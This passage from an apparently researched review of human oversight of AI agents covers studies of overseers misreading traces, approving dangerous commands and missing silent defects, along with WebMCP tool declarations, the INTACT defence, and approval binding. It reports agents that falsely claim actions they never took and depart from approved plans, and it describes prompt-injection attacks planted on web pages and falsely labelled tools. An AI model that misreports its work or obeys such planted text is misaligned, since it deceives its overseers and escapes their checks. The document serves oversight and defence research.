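The icons may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was wrong. The tick only repeated the agent's claim, but to an overseer it looks like the result of an inspection. A tick beside "Tickets are for Saturday" would be stronger evidence if the harness had taken the date from the museum's confirmation page.

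The setting may also have hidden a benefit, because participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves, which would tend to reduce any difference in results between the two displays. Several doubted that they would put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Misreading an accurate record

Showing overseers more detail does not always help them understand what an agent did. For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 employees of a technology company to design and try out an agent for a coffee chain's website. Participants could open a debugging view that showed the model's reasoning, the screenshot and the accessibility tree. One participant mistook the accessibility-tree text, which accurately listed what was on the page, for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

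The agent's reasoning could also mislead people. One participant asked for a large latte, and the agent added a medium to the cart but mentioned a large in its reasoning. The same participant had switched off the markers that highlight the agent's actions on the page, and did not notice when the agent added four croissants. Another participant expected one item at checkout and was surprised to find four.

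The 14 people watching the agent work had to follow the webpage and the chat panel at the same time. Seven paused the agent to keep up, and one stopped reading the chat and watched only the page.

Showing less information also caused problems. One participant's design showed only action names, such as "click" and "scroll". When asked for drinks with oat milk, the agent opened the menu categories one after another, and the participant could not tell what strategy it was using or whether that strategy was working.

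False reports are also a common complaint outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts from communities about AI agents and language models, many of them devoted to coding. They identified 6,623 descriptions of failures, and in about 10% of these the agent had reported actions it never took. One user found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. People post about what annoys them, so the figure does not measure how often agents make false reports.

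Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and some had never experienced the kind they rated. If the ratings are accurate, an overseer who opens the trace only when something looks wrong will mostly find the less serious mistakes.

### Checks that test the wrong thing

An overseer who distrusts the trace can check the result directly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well this works when 36 people oversee a coding agent. Each participant had six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

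One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, some of which had been approved, refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A test with a $60 charge and a $60 refund would, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in 71 tasks with a silent defect:

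- In 65, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests.
- In 40, a check addressed a risk connected with the requirements.
- In 35, a check produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, the participant then fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more in other ways, for a total of 28.

The most common failure was making checks that were not relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five others, the evidence of the defect was on the screen, but the participant missed its significance. Participants were still usually confident, rating their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived.

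Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when a task the agent completed correctly came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

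A user could make the same mistake with the museum tickets. If they compare "2 museum tickets, Saturday, $60" with the museum's page, the number, day and price will all match, but checking these doesn't test their assumption that they could get their money back.

### Approving dangerous commands

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies of finished answers knew that their job was to find mistakes, whereas approval requests usually interrupt people doing something else. Anthropic tested this situation with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

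Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers rejected six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers also caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change.

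Anthropic published these results to justify its switch to auto mode, and it built the check to stop dangerous commands. The announcement also does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same experiment, even though a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The result for people is harder to dismiss, because 13.6% is so low that correcting for a modest bias in the design would not make it a good score. The main doubt is whether testers had enough at stake, since the code was not theirs. A developer who might lose a week's work could well read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

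In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. But the experiment suggests that approval is weak evidence of safety. Take a command that is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and suppose that people approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then raises the chance that the command is harmless from 50% to:

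`97 / (97 + 86.4) ≈ 53%`

This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people and the 97% covers all prompts, including any dangerous ones.

### Not looking or not understanding

The testers may have done poorly because they clicked without reading, or because they read the command and could not tell what it did. A product should show fewer prompts if people do not read them, and describe the commands better if people do not understand them.

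The decline over a session suggests inattention, because a command does not become harder to understand after 50 prompts. But testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue during the session cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "Allow" from other software, and others may not have understood what they were reading. For example, `git reset --hard` can discard uncommitted work, but a beginner could not tell that from its wording.

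People can misunderstand what they look at. In the final Magentic-UI study, participants spent almost four minutes on each answer and still missed 11 of the 24 errors with each display. In five of the coding tasks with silent defects, participants produced the evidence themselves and misread it.

A further experiment could test whether testers approved commands because they didn't understand them or because they weren't paying attention. Half of the testers would see only the command, and the other half would also see a plain sentence such as "This permanently deletes the customer database". If the sentence greatly increased the number of rejections, many testers must have been reading the prompt without understanding the command. If rejections still fell after 50 prompts, inattention would be part of the problem too. Asking testers what they had approved, right after they clicked, would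 also help.

### Plans and single permissions

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan describes the work at a level where users have opinions. More people have a view about whether to rewrite a whole file than about one shell command among dozens.

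But the two percentages measure different things. Most single commands are routine, so approving nearly all of them may be right. A plan contains choices, and a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes drafting plans with an agent as a way to establish common ground before the work starts. Some of the 39% is probably this kind of negotiation. Nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans, so the difference between the percentages does not show that users would have caught one.

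Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared plans with other forms of oversight more directly. Their 48 participants used four strategies on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. The agent took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success at intervening to the same degree once such an action was visible.

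Interviews suggested that having a stop button was not enough, because users also had to recognise when their judgement was needed. Reviewing a plan helps with problems that users can foresee at the start, such as an agent intending to search for Sunday tickets, but it helps less with refund terms that appear only on the last page.

Agents also depart from plans. In Mittal and colleagues' collection of complaints, about 11% of the failures were departures from the expected course of the work, including from plans the user had approved. An overseer who carefully screens out bad plans may still get something other than the plan they accepted.

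Many users no longer approve every action. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users may still be overseeing the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to move from answering prompts to interrupting when they see a reason.

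### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

Dark patterns are website designs that trick people into agreeing to things they do not want, such as an already ticked box to share personal data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people avoid these tricks better when they supervise an agent than when they do the task themselves.

The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed.

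In Tang and colleagues' results table, supervisors did better in ten of the 16 tasks and worse in two. In the remaining four, everyone avoided the trick in both conditions. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that supervision helped in 14 tasks.

The comparison is also with people working alone, so it does not show how much a supervisor adds to the agent. In an earlier phase, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks by itself, and a supervisor could do well on those by letting the recording run. In the other five, Operator had stopped and asked for confirmation, so the person's decision mattered more:

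| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| An unnecessary request to register | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on only ten to twelve people. Supervisors did better on four of the five tricks, but fewer than half of the supervisors avoided the last two.

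Supervisors who avoided a trick did not always understand it. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. When supervising, they tended to focus on whatever the agent had selected. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants also lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas a user who wants to go to the museum on Saturday has a reason to let the agent carry on.

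When the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved most of the dangerous commands, and they could face 50 or more prompts in a session. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they make it likely that people read a rare request about a purchase more carefully than the latest in a long series of technical ones.

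### The most useful level of description

People seem to have done best with descriptions of what the agent was trying to achieve, such as a plan or a list of requirements and assumptions. They did worse with sequences of steps, and worst with single commands and raw page data. An overseer of the museum purchase should therefore do better with "two tickets for Saturday, assuming you don't need a refund" than with a list of clicks.

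The evidence for this ranking is thin. The only direct comparison of summaries at different levels had 12 participants and used different tasks for each summary. When the researchers built the best summary into a full interface and tested it on 12 more people, it did not help them catch more errors. Chen and colleagues' study of 48 participants provides better evidence for plans, mainly as a way to prevent problems. Anthropic's sample of 1,053 testers is by far the largest, but they all saw single commands, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with a plan. Many of the other participants worked for technology companies and probably understood agents better than most users do.

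A high-level description can also omit the fact that matters. For example, "Complete the booking" doesn't mention the refund terms. An approval request could keep the purpose and add the facts most likely to change the user's mind: "Pay $60 for two Saturday tickets. The museum gives no refunds. This assumes that both of you can go." None of these experiments compared a request like that with a shorter one.

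## Action descriptions declared by websites or derived by browsers

A harness needs a source for a fact like "The museum gives no refunds" before it can put it in an approval request. The model can read the page and write the description itself, but it may misread the page. Since 2025, researchers and browser makers have proposed two other sources. The museum could declare what its booking function does, or the browser could derive from the page what each button can do and who put it there.

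A description that agent and overseer can both rely on should pass four tests:

- Truth: does the action do what the description states?
- Coverage: does the description include the decision-relevant facts, such as the refund terms?
- Level: can a person judge it? Most people can judge "Pay $60 for two tickets", but not "Click `ref_15`".
- Authorship: who wrote it, and what does the writer gain if the overseer approves?

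Who wrote a description matters because overseers can rarely check for themselves whether it is true and complete. The museum knows its own refund policy better than any outsider, but it also gains from the sale.

### How a page declares a tool

WebMCP is a draft browser interface that lets a web page offer its functions to agents as "tools". On a museum's website, for example, an agent can call a ticket-buying tool with a date and a number of visitors instead of finding the calendar and clicking through the form. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to software on servers. WebMCP uses MCP's idea of a tool, but its tools run inside the open page, where the user is already logged in.

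The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, which has published technical notes on the draft, lists the parts of a tool: a name, a description in plain language, a schema for the inputs, the function that does the work, and optional annotations. A declaration for the museum might look like this, with `checkout` standing for the museum's own code:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
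  name: "buy_tickets",
  description: "Buy adult tickets for one day. Charges the saved card. No refunds.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      date: { type: "string", format: "date" },
      adults: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 }
    },
    required: ["date", "adults"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false },
  async execute({ date, adults }) {
    return await checkout(date, adults);
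  }
});
```

The agent asks the browser for the page's tools and receives this one's name, description, schema and annotations. To buy the tickets, it sends a call in the form that Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration page with a booking widget, uses for its own example:

```
{
  "tool": "buy_tickets",
  "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-12", "adults": 2 }
}
```

The browser then runs the museum's function and returns the result to the agent. Before that happens, agent and overseer have different parts of the transaction:

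| Information | The agent | The overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and description | Receives both | Sees them only if the harness displays them |
| Date and number of tickets | Supplies them | Sees them if the approval request lists the arguments |
| Refund terms | Receives them, because this museum included them | Sees them only on the page, or if the harness or model passes them on |
| The $60 total | Does not get it from the declaration | Sees it if the page displays it |
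| The code in `checkout` | Does not receive it | Does not see it |

An overseer could understand this call far more easily than a click on `ref_15`. But the call doesn't include the price, because the museum's function calculates it afterward. The museum could fix this by adding either a separate tool that returns a quote or an input for the highest total the user will accept.

A site can also make a tool out of an ordinary form. According to *What Is WebMCP?*, a third-party guide, the developer adds `toolname` and `tooldescription` to the form and `toolparamdescription` to its fields, and the browser builds the schema. The museum's version could begin like this:

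```
<form toolname="buy_tickets"
      tooldescription="Buy adult tickets. No refunds.">
```

The annotations are hints for the agent and its harness. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, such as one that looks up opening hours. `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose results may include text from outsiders. If the museum had a tool that returned visitor reviews, this hint would signal that the agent should examine them with more suspicion, because a review could contain instructions aimed at agents.

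### A draft that kept changing

WebMCP is still experimental. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, is neither a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard nor on the W3C standards track. Nabors (2026), in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents*, reports that the group removed two of WebMCP's functions in March, replaced a third weeks later, and moved the whole interface from the browser's `navigator` object to `document`. Sample code from early 2026 may therefore no longer work.

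Google and Microsoft are testing WebMCP through origin trials, which let a site turn on an unfinished feature for its visitors for a limited time. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* planned a trial in Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated that the feature would ship in 157. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated 2 December, says developers can test it in Edge 159 or later and warns that the design may change. An unofficial guide, also called *WebMCP*, reports the group's list of implementations as of 5 November. ChatGPT's desktop application supported WebMCP and Brave had an experimental version, while the makers of Firefox and Safari were still discussing their positions.

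As of 20 August, W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviews were all still open, and there was only a draft threat model, according to the meeting minutes in *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

The provision for user confirmation has changed too. In February, Brosset (2026) described a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that a tool could use to ask the user for confirmation before going ahead. In W3C's minutes for 14 May, Brandon Walderman, one of the draft's editors, explained the limitation that the page asks the user and collects the answer, while the agent receives only the final result. An agent might therefore never learn that the user had seen the refund terms.

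In June, the group discussed replacing this function with `requestUserInput()`, which would have three modes. In "interactive" mode, the page deals with the user directly. In "form" mode, the agent's software displays the questions and returns the answers to the tool. In "url" mode, the user visits a separate address, which keeps passwords and other secrets away from the agent. According to W3C's minutes for 11 June, the group agreed to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the others. "Form" mode would give the agent's side the most evidence of what the user had agreed to, but Dominic Farolino, another editor, had become sceptical of it, partly because web pages already have forms.

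The site still decides whether to ask for confirmation. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that a site can request a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as purchases. The agent's harness may also ask for approval, so a user buying the museum tickets could get two prompts. If the museum and the maker of the harness each left confirmation to the other, the user would get none.

### Why "cannot be undone" is hard to declare

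`readOnlyHint` distinguishes tools that only read data from tools that change something, but it puts a nonrefundable purchase in the same class as adding a ticket to a basket. MCP's annotations also let a server mark a tool as destructive, as safe to repeat, or as reaching outside its local environment (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

At the May meeting, the WebMCP group discussed a hint for actions that are reversible or have serious consequences. Johann Hofmann, who had raised the issue, gave the example of email, where a user can undo a draft but not a sent message. A calendar invitation is harder to classify because the user can delete it, but other guests may already have seen it. Hofmann suggested that it might be more useful to indicate whether other people would notice the action.

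Farolino proposed putting such warnings in the tool's description, where the model could weigh them against what the user wanted. Hofmann objected that the hints were not meant for the model. A harness can apply a fixed rule to a true-or-false hint without relying on the model. For instance, it can withhold every irreversible tool from an agent that is not fully trusted. A free-text warning works only if the model interprets it correctly.

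Both have a point, and the museum tickets show why a declaration may need both kinds of information. A true-or-false field can't hold "No refunds after Friday noon", but a harness needs something simpler than that sentence to trigger an approval request every time. The group resolved only to identify use cases for hints.

### When the declaration is wrong

The browser runs a tool's function regardless of what the tool's description contains. A dishonest site could declare a tool called `check_price`, mark it as read-only, and have the function place an order. Chrome for Developers explains in security guidance from June that the read-only hint helps an agent decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A false hint could therefore prevent the approval request that might have exposed it. Google's example extension for testing tools always treats the annotations as accurate, which is reasonable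 in a demonstration but would be risky in a product.

Dishonest sites can already mislead people about what an action does. For example, a button labelled "See price" could also place an order. But visitors can see the button's label and some will complain when they are charged, whereas normally only models see a tool's description. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group criticised the design of early 2026 because it gave users no visible sign that a site had registered tools. The harness can reduce this problem by showing the overseer the tool's name and description beside the call's arguments.

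Honest mistakes are probably more common than fraud. InfoQ (2026) describes a site whose refund tool still works although the refund policy behind it is out of date, so the agent "can execute the wrong action cleanly". The museum could change its terms on the page and forget to update the tool's description. The agent and the overseer would then have conflicting accounts of the same purchase, both from the museum. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested often followed a page's structure when it contradicted the screenshot, so an agent may well follow an outdated declaration too.

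A declared description covers only what the site chooses to include. A museum that prints its refund terms in small grey type has no strong reason to put them in a tool description, except perhaps to avoid disputes with customers whose agents missed them. A site also cannot declare facts it has no access to, such as that the user's friend has not replied.

WebMCP does best on level of abstraction. "Buy tickets, 12 December, two adults" is close to the descriptions that people seem to judge best, and the agent uses the same terms in its call. This advantage depends on how developers divide their sites into tools. If a developer instead declared `select_date`, `set_quantity` and `press_confirm` as three separate tools, the overseer would again have to read a list of steps.

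Tool declarations are supposed to come from the site itself, but some may come from other companies. By default, frames from other companies cannot register tools. However, a script that another company supplies and the site loads into its own page runs with the page's authority, so it could presumably register a tool that looks like the site's own.

### Whether a second interface helps

Lù and colleagues made the general case for such interfaces before most of this work on WebMCP. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that the two existing kinds of website interface do not suit agents, because user interfaces are for people and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs exchange data, are for developers. The paper proposes a third kind, the agentic web interface, for agents that either assist a user interactively or complete a task alone.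 *Building the Web for Agents* (2025), which presents a declarative framework called VOIX, summarises the proposal as standardised interfaces that are safe, transparent and efficient for agents to use.

These are aims for a class of interface, so results on the four tests will depend on the design. Standardisation could help with level and coverage. If every ticket seller had to fill in a field for refund terms, an approval request could always include them, and an empty field would be a warning. Standardisation would not ensure that the entries were true, and the site would probably still write them.

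A separate interface also changes what the agent and overseer have in common. When both use the ordinary page, they start from the same document, although they receive it in different forms. An agent that calls `buy_tickets` may never process the page where the user would have seen the refund terms. However, it works with dates, tickets and purchases, which the user understands, instead of coordinates and element numbers.

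Some members of W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for the web, would prefer to add more meaning to ordinary HTML. For example, a button could carry a machine-readable label for "nonrefundable purchase", and the agent would use the same page as everyone else. This would keep what the agent reads closer to what people see, since developers changing a button are less likely to forget to update a label attached to it.

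Farolino (2026) replied to these members in August, when the architecture group had not taken a formal position. He argued that AI companies had independently settled on tools, and that agents using them did better than agents operating the screen. One of his examples is Apple's Siri, which operates Mac applications only through actions their developers have declared. Mac applications already have detailed accessibility information, so if better labels were enough, Apple would have had less reason to add a separate layer of declared actions.

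This is fair evidence about what suits the makers of agents, but it doesn't show that users understand declared actions better. Farolino also mentions as an advantage that tools might eventually run in service workers, which are scripts that a browser can run in the background without an open page. That could make oversight harder, because the overseer would have no live view.

For now, WebMCP does not completely separate the agent's interface from the user's, because its tools run in the open page and can update what the user sees. The draft allows the museum's tool to fill in the visible order before charging the card, so that the user can compare the call with the page. It also allows the tool to charge the card first and only then display "Thank you", in which case the decision is made where the user cannot see it.

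### Deriving the facts from the page

In October 2026, Iqbal took the opposite approach with INTACT, a system that does not ask websites to declare anything. Iqbal argues that sites adopt even well-established security measures slowly and incompletely. A site's owner also could not label everything in advance, because scripts from advertisers and other third parties add and change elements while the page loads. (The site itself is the first party.)

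INTACT works in four stages:

1. While the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element.
2. It combines these records with the DOM and the accessibility tree in a representation called GENTREE. Each element gets an entry for its origin, the ways an agent can interact with it, and the effects that those interactions can have.
3. The model considers one element at a time. It receives the user's request, that element's markup, and a short log of earlier operations, but no text from any other element. It decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, what to do with it.
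4. The harness carries out a step only if the element allows it, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

Fixed rules determine the entries. There are 10 kinds of interaction, such as clicking and typing, and 13 kinds of effect, such as sending a request to a server. Under the rules, words inside a link count as clickable because the link is clickable, and a disabled button allows no interaction. The rules do not depend on an element's text, so a paragraph that reads "Click here to continue" does not count as clickable unless it is inside a link or button.

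Recording the scripts matters because a browser attributes anything a script adds to a page to the page's own site. In Iqbal's data, an advertiser's script had created a "Buy Now" button that looked like part of the site it was on. Across 1,270 real home pages, the browser's standard attribution missed 58.7% of third-party elements. On average, it attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while GENTREE attributed 22.7%. It also missed about nine in ten third-party text fields.

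### Attacks and disrupted tasks

Iqbal then planted one attack on each of 1,091 of these pages. Some attacks were notes asking the agent to click another element. On the museum's page, for example, an advertiser's note might tell AI assistants to select an annual membership before continuing. The others were input fields that asked the agent to fill them with text copied from elsewhere on the page.

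The test instructed the model to obey planted text even when it conflicted with the user's task, so the results show how the system behaves after the model has been fooled. When the model planned from the whole page, it followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through the planning stage, and these could only reach the user as requests for consent.

Planning one element at a time worked very well against the notes, because a note could influence only the decision about itself and had nothing to click. The method worked less well when the attacker supplied something clickable. Of the 140 attacks that got through, 132 used the attacker's own fields, and in 101 of those the model proposed to click a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. The model never copied the requested text, because it had not received that text.

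A person would have to stop the remaining attacks, and Iqbal did not test whether people do. An overseer asked to approve a click on "Continue" may well approve it. The request would be much more useful if it read, "This button comes from an advertiser, not from the museum."

Isolation also makes the agent somewhat less effective. Iqbal reports that it disrupted 40 of the 1,091 tasks (3.7%), meaning that a model acting as judge found that the whole-page plan selected suitable elements and INTACT's plan did not. This figure probably understates failure in use, because the judge was the same model that had made the plans, it could not reach a verdict on about a third of them, and nobody carried out the steps. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans as clearly inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the whole-page plans.

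INTACT's planner was also slow, taking a median of 83 seconds per task instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. On a page where prices change, the agent's information could go out of date even in 12.5 seconds.

### Which steps reach the user

In ordinary tasks, 48% of the planned steps, or about one and a half per task, sent something out of the browser. Searching for opening hours sends a request just as buying a ticket does, and nobody can recall a request once a server has received it. INTACT could therefore ask for consent before every such step, but users would probably soon stop reading the prompts, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

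Asking only about third-party elements sharply reduces the number of consent requests. These elements accounted for 10.1% of the steps, all in 112 tasks, so the user would get no requests in the other 979. Not all the remaining requests are useful. In 58 of the 112 tasks, they concerned a cookie or privacy dialog. In another 22, the supposed third party was the site's own content on a different web domain. Only 32 tasks involved an embedded service such as a calendar or video player.

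Under this rule, INTACT would click the museum's "Confirm" button without asking, because the museum itself created the button, even though the click makes a nonrefundable $60 ticket purchase. If the museum uses a payment company's card form, INTACT would ask before typing in the card number because the form belongs to a third party, but it would ask only about whose form it is, not whether to buy the tickets.

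This is not a flaw in INTACT as a defence against planted instructions, which is what Iqbal designed it for. It assumes that the site is honest and that the user wants the task done. Iqbal explicitly leaves it to a separate layer of software to judge whether a request amounts to a purchase, so a product that used INTACT would still need its own rule about spending money.

### Facts without a purpose

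INTACT's strength is that its descriptions are accurate. Text on a page cannot make it describe a heading as a button, or an advertiser's button as the museum's. The records can still be wrong, because the instrumentation runs alongside the page's own scripts, and a hostile script could interfere with it. The effects are also predictions about what an element can do. Submitting a form, for example, might close a dialog or place an order, so GENTREE classifies it as "undetermined".

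The labels' other strength is their authorship, since fixed rules produce them and the museum gains nothing from them. They also show the overseer who wrote each element, which a tool declaration does not.

INTACT does much worse on coverage and level. The description "Click, send request, created by the first party" applies to both the museum's search button and its "Confirm" button. Few users could judge that description, and those who could would not learn from it that one of the buttons spends $60. A browser can observe that a request leaves the computer, but the request's purpose depends on what the museum does with it.

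Isolation keeps an advertiser's note away from the model's decision, but it also keeps out relevant information. When the model decides about "Confirm", it does not receive the line "Tickets are non-refundable", because that line is a different element. The harness would have to collect the refund terms separately and show them to the user.

Declared and derived descriptions therefore supply different facts about the same purchase:

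| Fact about the purchase | WebMCP declaration and call | GENTREE entry for "Confirm" |
|---|---|---|
| It buys two tickets for 12 December | Yes | No |
| It is nonrefundable | If the museum included the terms | No |
| The museum created the control | No | Yes |
| It can send a request that nobody can recall | No, only that the tool is not read-only | Yes |
| The friend has not replied | No | No |

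A harness that had both the site's declaration and the browser's derived facts could take an action's purpose from the declaration and use the derived facts to check who was offering the action. The check would be incomplete because INTACT labels elements on a page, and a tool written in JavaScript need not correspond to any element. Watching the tool's network traffic would not show whether it was read-only, since even looking up a price sends a request. Iqbal mentions another system, ceLLMate, which assumes that each site publishes a map from its requests to their meanings. A harness could compare the tool's requests with that map, but it would still be relying on the site's own description.

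Tools made from forms are better suited to combining declared descriptions with GENTREE's provenance records. The description "Buy adult tickets. No refunds." would belong to a particular form on the page, and GENTREE could record who created that form and whether a third party had changed it. The overseer could see the same form with its fields filled in. An approval request could then read: "Buy two adult tickets for 12 December. The museum's own form states that there are no refunds." The harness would still need a binding, a technical guarantee that the form it submits is the one the user approved.

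Support for form-based tools is weaker, however. According to the unofficial guide to WebMCP, these tools are still being explored, and the specification defines only the JavaScript interface. Farolino reports that Mozilla's support is specifically for the JavaScript interface.

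## Ensuring that the approved description matches the executed action

Suppose the user reads and understands "Buy two adult tickets for 12 December. $60, no refunds" and presses "Approve", but the harness submits the art museum's form instead of the science museum's. The description was accurate for the science museum's form, but nothing bound it to that form, so the harness could submit a different one.

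Binding, truth and comprehension can fail separately:

- Binding fails when the harness submits a different form from the one in the approval request.
- Truth fails when the harness submits the right form but the request describes it wrongly, for instance by giving a total of $60 when the museum charges $64.
- Comprehension fails when the form and the description are both right, but the user misunderstands the description or never reads it.

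### The Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency owners have faced this problem for years. A transaction is a string of data that the owner approves with a digital signature, which is valid only for that exact data. But *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) points out that wallets often show people only fragments of what the data mean. Approving data that one cannot read is called blind signing.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Several authorised people, with no AI agent involved, approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer from an offline wallet to an online one. The transaction that reached their hardware wallets (small devices that hold the signing keys) instead gave the attackers control of the offline wallet. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the attackers had compromised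 the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the approval interface, and changed the interface's code.

The signers did not verify the full details on those devices, and doing so might have been difficult anyway. Collins (2026) explains in *Blind Signing* that a hardware wallet may show only a long string of letters and digits on a three-line display.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) notes that the attackers did not break the cryptography. The signatures were valid for the transaction that the network executed, but nothing tied that transaction to the description on the signers' screens. As a result, the signers authorized a takeover of the wallet when they meant to approve a transfer.

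### The parts of Clear Signing

The stolen funds were held on the Ethereum blockchain. On 12 May 2026, a group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard called Clear Signing. Its aim is "What You See Is What You Sign" (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*).

Many Ethereum transactions call a function in a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. A wallet that displays only the function's name could mislead the user. Collins points out that a developer can name a function anything, so a function called `deposit` might withdraw money. Numbers are also unclear without context. In a currency with six decimal places, `1000000` means one unit.

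Clear Signing has four main parts, three of which have numbers as proposed Ethereum standards:

- ERC-7730 defines a descriptor, a file that translates a contract's functions and values into readable fields. The contract's developers would normally write it.
- A public registry, hosted by the Ethereum Foundation, collects descriptors. Anyone can copy it.
- ERC-8176 lets reviewers publish attestations, which are signed statements that a descriptor faithfully represents its contract.
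- ERC-8213 provides a way to compare the raw data on two devices when there is no descriptor.

### One approval, step by step

Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the example of sending one USDT, a digital token issued by Tether. With a wallet that checks attestations, the approval would go like this:

1. An application prepares the transaction and sends it to the wallet.
2. The wallet finds a descriptor that lists the same contract address on the same blockchain. It must not apply a descriptor written for another contract.
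3. The wallet checks that a reviewer it trusts has attested to the descriptor and has not revoked the attestation.
4. The wallet identifies the function from a short code at the start of the data, then translates the values.
5. The owner reads the translation and approves it.
6. The wallet signs the original data, and the network executes them.

The translation in step 4 works as follows:

| In the transaction | In the descriptor | On the wallet's screen |
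|---|---|---|
| `0xa9059cbb` | The function `transfer`, whose purpose is "Send" | Send |
| `1000000` | An amount of USDT, with six decimal places | Amount: 1 USDT |
| A 40-digit address | A recipient, to show by name if a trusted source has one | To: vitalik.eth |

The wallet produces the description from the same data it signs. A compromised web page can still send the wallet a malicious transaction, but it can no longer supply the description the owner reads on the device.

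Translations can be incomplete even in a demonstration of the standard. Collins, whose company helped develop it, translates a transaction with the same nested structure as the one in the Bybit theft. The output correctly identifies a deposit with a lending service but gives the amount as "1000000", the kind of bare number that Collins criticises earlier in the article.

When no descriptor exists, a wallet that supports ERC-8213 can show a digest, a short fingerprint of the data:

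`digest = keccak256(length of the data, followed by the data)`

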